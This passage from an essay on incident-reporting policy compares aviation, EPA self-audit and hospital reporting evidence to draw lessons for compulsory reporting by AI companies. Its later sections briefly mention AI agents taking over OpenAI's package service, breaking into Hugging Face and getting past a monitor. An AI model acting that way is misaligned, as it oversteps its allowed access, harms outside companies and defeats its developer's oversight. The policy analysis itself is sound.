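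Some evidence on how punishment affects reporting comes from the Netherlands. In 1998 a Delta airliner at Amsterdam abandoned its takeoff because a Boeing 747 under tow was crossing the runway. Prosecutors charged three controllers, and the court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. According to Moxon, an aviation journalist, the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol claimed that reporting then fell by half. Eurocontrol gave this figure while arguing against such prosecutions. A 2009 thesis, *What Is the Relationship*, also found that people in some fields became less willing to report as prosecutors applied the criminal law more forcefully. It relied on 57 interviews and 35 questionnaires, so it mostly records what people believed had happened.

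### The EPA's discount for companies that confess

A pilot who nearly hits another aircraft usually knows it, but a company often has to search for its violations. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) reports that Occidental Petroleum had to check 140,000 points for leaks to comply with the law at its Texas plants, producing at least 4 million measurements. The paper also points out that when a company finds a violation, a regulator may become more likely to find it too, or the company may at least believe so. People now have the same worry about AI companies and their logs.

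The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to reduce that worry in 1995 with its Audit Policy. According to Stafford's *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, the policy reduces or removes civil penalties for violations that a company finds through a documented self-audit, discloses and corrects within 60 days. The reduction applies to the part of a fine based on the seriousness of the violation. The EPA can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law, so the policy doesn't make pollution profitable.

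Companies used the policy mostly to disclose minor violations. Pfaff and Sanchirico concluded that they seldom used it for significant ones. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found that companies were more likely to use it for failures to file required reports than for illegal emissions or permit violations. A count of disclosures can therefore overstate a safe harbor's success.

Researchers disagree about whether inspections lead companies to disclose more. In *Coerced Confessions*, Short and Toffel (2008) used data on disclosures under the policy and found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study's main weakness is that regulators don't choose their targets at random. A plant with many violations may attract more inspectors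 and also have more to disclose. The data also can't show which violations companies found but didn't disclose.

*Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* found no evidence that inspections or enforcement led companies to use the policy. It compared all 551 companies that disclosed a violation between October 1998 and September 2000 with a random sample of 551 that didn't use the policy but were found to have broken an environmental law. Inspections are one of the main ways violations are discovered, so the comparison group probably included unusually many inspected companies. That would tend to hide any effect of inspections, so Short and Toffel's result is the more convincing of the two.

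Stafford's later research supports the same conclusion. In a 2007 article on hazardous waste, she found that frequently inspected facilities were more likely to disclose violations and that facilities that disclosed were less likely to be inspected soon afterwards. The second finding is awkward for regulators, because a company could disclose a minor violation to avoid an inspection that might uncover a worse one.

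It is harder to show that disclosure leads to better behavior. *Virtue or Else*, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, reports Short's later finding that companies that commit to policing themselves comply better with the law, but only under certain conditions.

Many states went further than the EPA. *Cooperation With Government Agencies Under Environmental Audit Privilege/Immunity Laws, Rules, and Policies* counts 27 states that have passed laws protecting environmental audits since 1993. A privilege law keeps the audit document out of legal proceedings, and an immunity law protects the company from penalties for violations it discloses. The EPA opposed both because they could hide information from the public and make enforcement harder.

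Economists who compared industries across the states from 1989 to 2003 found that privilege and limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution, while sweeping immunity increased it. They attribute the increase to companies having less reason to prevent pollution when immunity is sweeping. They measured toxic emissions because many of the hazardous-waste violations Stafford had studied have little direct connection with how much a plant pollutes. States that pass generous laws may differ from others in ways the economists couldn't measure, but their result is a good reason not to let AI companies escape all penalties by reporting.

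### What hospitals fail to notice

Denmark extended its aviation approach to medicine with a patient-safety law in 2004. Hospital staff must report both harm to patients and near misses, and their reports can't be used to punish them. A later study found that hospitals had been slow to draw lessons from the reports or give feedback, and that, despite the ban on punishment, they still seemed to focus on the individual who made the mistake.

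In medicine, researchers can estimate how many events went unreported, which they mostly can't do in aviation or pollution control. They can read patients' records, list the mistakes they find and check how many appear in the hospital's reporting system.

In a 2007 British Medical Journal study, Ali Sari and colleagues compared staff reports of safety incidents with the records of 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. They found 303 incidents in the records, while staff had reported 54. Only 33 incidents were on both lists. This overlap implies a total of about 496 incidents, of which staff reported 11 percent or less. The same method could be used with two searches of an AI developer's logs. The study covered only one hospital, and reviewers can disagree about what counts as an incident.

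American figures are similar. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department compared hospitals' own reporting systems with harm that doctors had found in the records of Medicare patients. Staff had reported about 14 percent of the events. In most of the other cases, they had not thought the event was something they should report, which seems to have been a bigger problem than any fear of punishment.

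The inspector general also examined compulsory reporting to the states. About 12 percent of harmful events met a state's reporting requirements, but hospitals reported only about 1 percent of all harmful events. Hospitals had not identified most of the reportable events in their own systems, so the inspector general thought they more often missed events than hid them. This matters for AI because OpenAI was also slow to notice what its agents had done.

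The hospital studies can't show whether the reporting duty made staff look less carefully for errors, because they don't compare the same hospitals before and after it began. They also mostly measure what individual nurses and doctors did, and a hospital's lawyers had little influence over whether a nurse noticed a wrong dose.

### Separating the duty from the penalty and the inspection

If compulsory reporting worked in Denmark, the reason may be the immunity that came with it rather than the duty to report. The table shows what governments changed in the main cases.

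| Case | Duty to report | Protection for reporters | Inspection or enforcement | What happened to reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US near collisions, 1972 | None | The FAA withdrew immunity | No known change | Fell from 1,620 a year to 231 |
| US aviation, 1976 | None | NASA replaced the FAA as recipient | No known change | Rose about tenfold |
| Danish aviation, 1997–98 | No known change | Reports became public | No known change | Fell by half |
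| Danish aviation, 2001 | Introduced | Immunity and confidentiality introduced | Pilots and controllers had to report the same events | Lost separation roughly tripled; pilots' reports rose by over 75 percent |
| EPA Audit Policy | None under the policy | Lower fines everywhere, and immunity in some states | Varied between facilities | More disclosure after enforcement and where companies had immunity |

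The evidence is strongest for the effect of protecting those who report, because in three of the five cases this protection changed while the duty to report apparently stayed the same. The effects were large and in the expected direction. None of these cases was a proper experiment, but it would be a strange coincidence if something else had caused all three effects.

Most of the evidence that punishment discourages reporting concerns penalties for the original mistake, not penalties for hiding it. Denmark removed the penalty for the mistake in most cases but added a fine for failing to report it, and reporting rose. So the aviation evidence gives no reason to think that fining companies for concealment is harmful in itself, provided that a candid report doesn't expose them to something worse.

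The evidence that inspection encourages disclosure is weaker but still useful. Short and Toffel's results suggest that a company is more likely to report its own violations when it thinks it may be inspected, and Denmark's overlapping duties may have had a similar effect on air traffic controllers. The audits in the worked example, where a company decides whether to search its logs, rely on the same mechanism.

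No case in the table isolates the effect of a duty to report. The American hospitals come closest, since they had such a duty and most reportable events were still never reported to the states. That shows a duty can fail, but not that it discourages disclosure. On this question, supporters and critics of compulsory AI reporting are both relying mostly on theory.

### How AI companies differ

NASA could protect the identity of a pilot who reported an incident because there were hundreds of thousands of other pilots. There are too few frontier AI developers for that. If an anonymous report described agents attacking a platform where people share AI models, readers would know which developer it came from. An agency could keep the report secret, but it would then have trouble passing on the lesson, which was the purpose of NASA's system.

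A single AI incident can also be far more serious than the events that aviation regulators forgive. The American and Danish systems protect people who report near misses and minor mistakes, but both exclude accidents. The July break-in at Hugging Face was more like an accident because it damaged an outside company, while the June takeover of OpenAI's package service stayed inside OpenAI and was more like a near miss. The aviation precedent therefore supports protecting a report about the takeover much more than one about the break-in.

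The need for secrecy also makes incident reports harder to share in AI than in aviation. A pilot who admits to misreading a chart reveals nothing useful to a rival airline, and NASA can publish the account in its monthly bulletin. An AI developer's account of how its agents got past a monitor might help a competitor, a thief or another agent. Officials would have to remove details before sharing it, and another company might need those details to fix the same fault.

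The most important difference from aviation is that AI incident reports come from companies rather than individuals. A pilot risks his or her own license and usually knows what happened. A company decides how much to spend looking for incidents, has lawyers who can review every sentence of a report, and may face lawsuits that no regulator can waive. Aviation can show how people treat mistakes they already know about, but not whether a reporting duty would lead a company to read fewer of its logs. The EPA's policy is a better comparison for that question, but studies of it counted disclosures, not the searches that led to them. Nobody seems to have measured whether a reporting duty made companies search less.

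Nuclear power may be the closest match to AI development, because it has fairly few operators, costly accidents and reports that companies must file. Finlayson and Ims found in 1983 that these reports were generally too brief to show why plant staff had made mistakes, and that the regulator was about to require fewer of them. This supports the fear that companies will tell the government as little as they can, though the reporting form may have been partly to blame.

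One proposal was to let workers at nuclear plants report voluntarily and in confidence to a neutral organization, as pilots report to NASA. The same idea could work for AI. An engineer at OpenAI could have reported the June alert without waiting for the company to decide whether it was an incident. But NASA's system mainly protects pilots from the FAA, while an engineer would also need protection from their employer. Only a few people see each alert, so the company could probably guess who had reported it.
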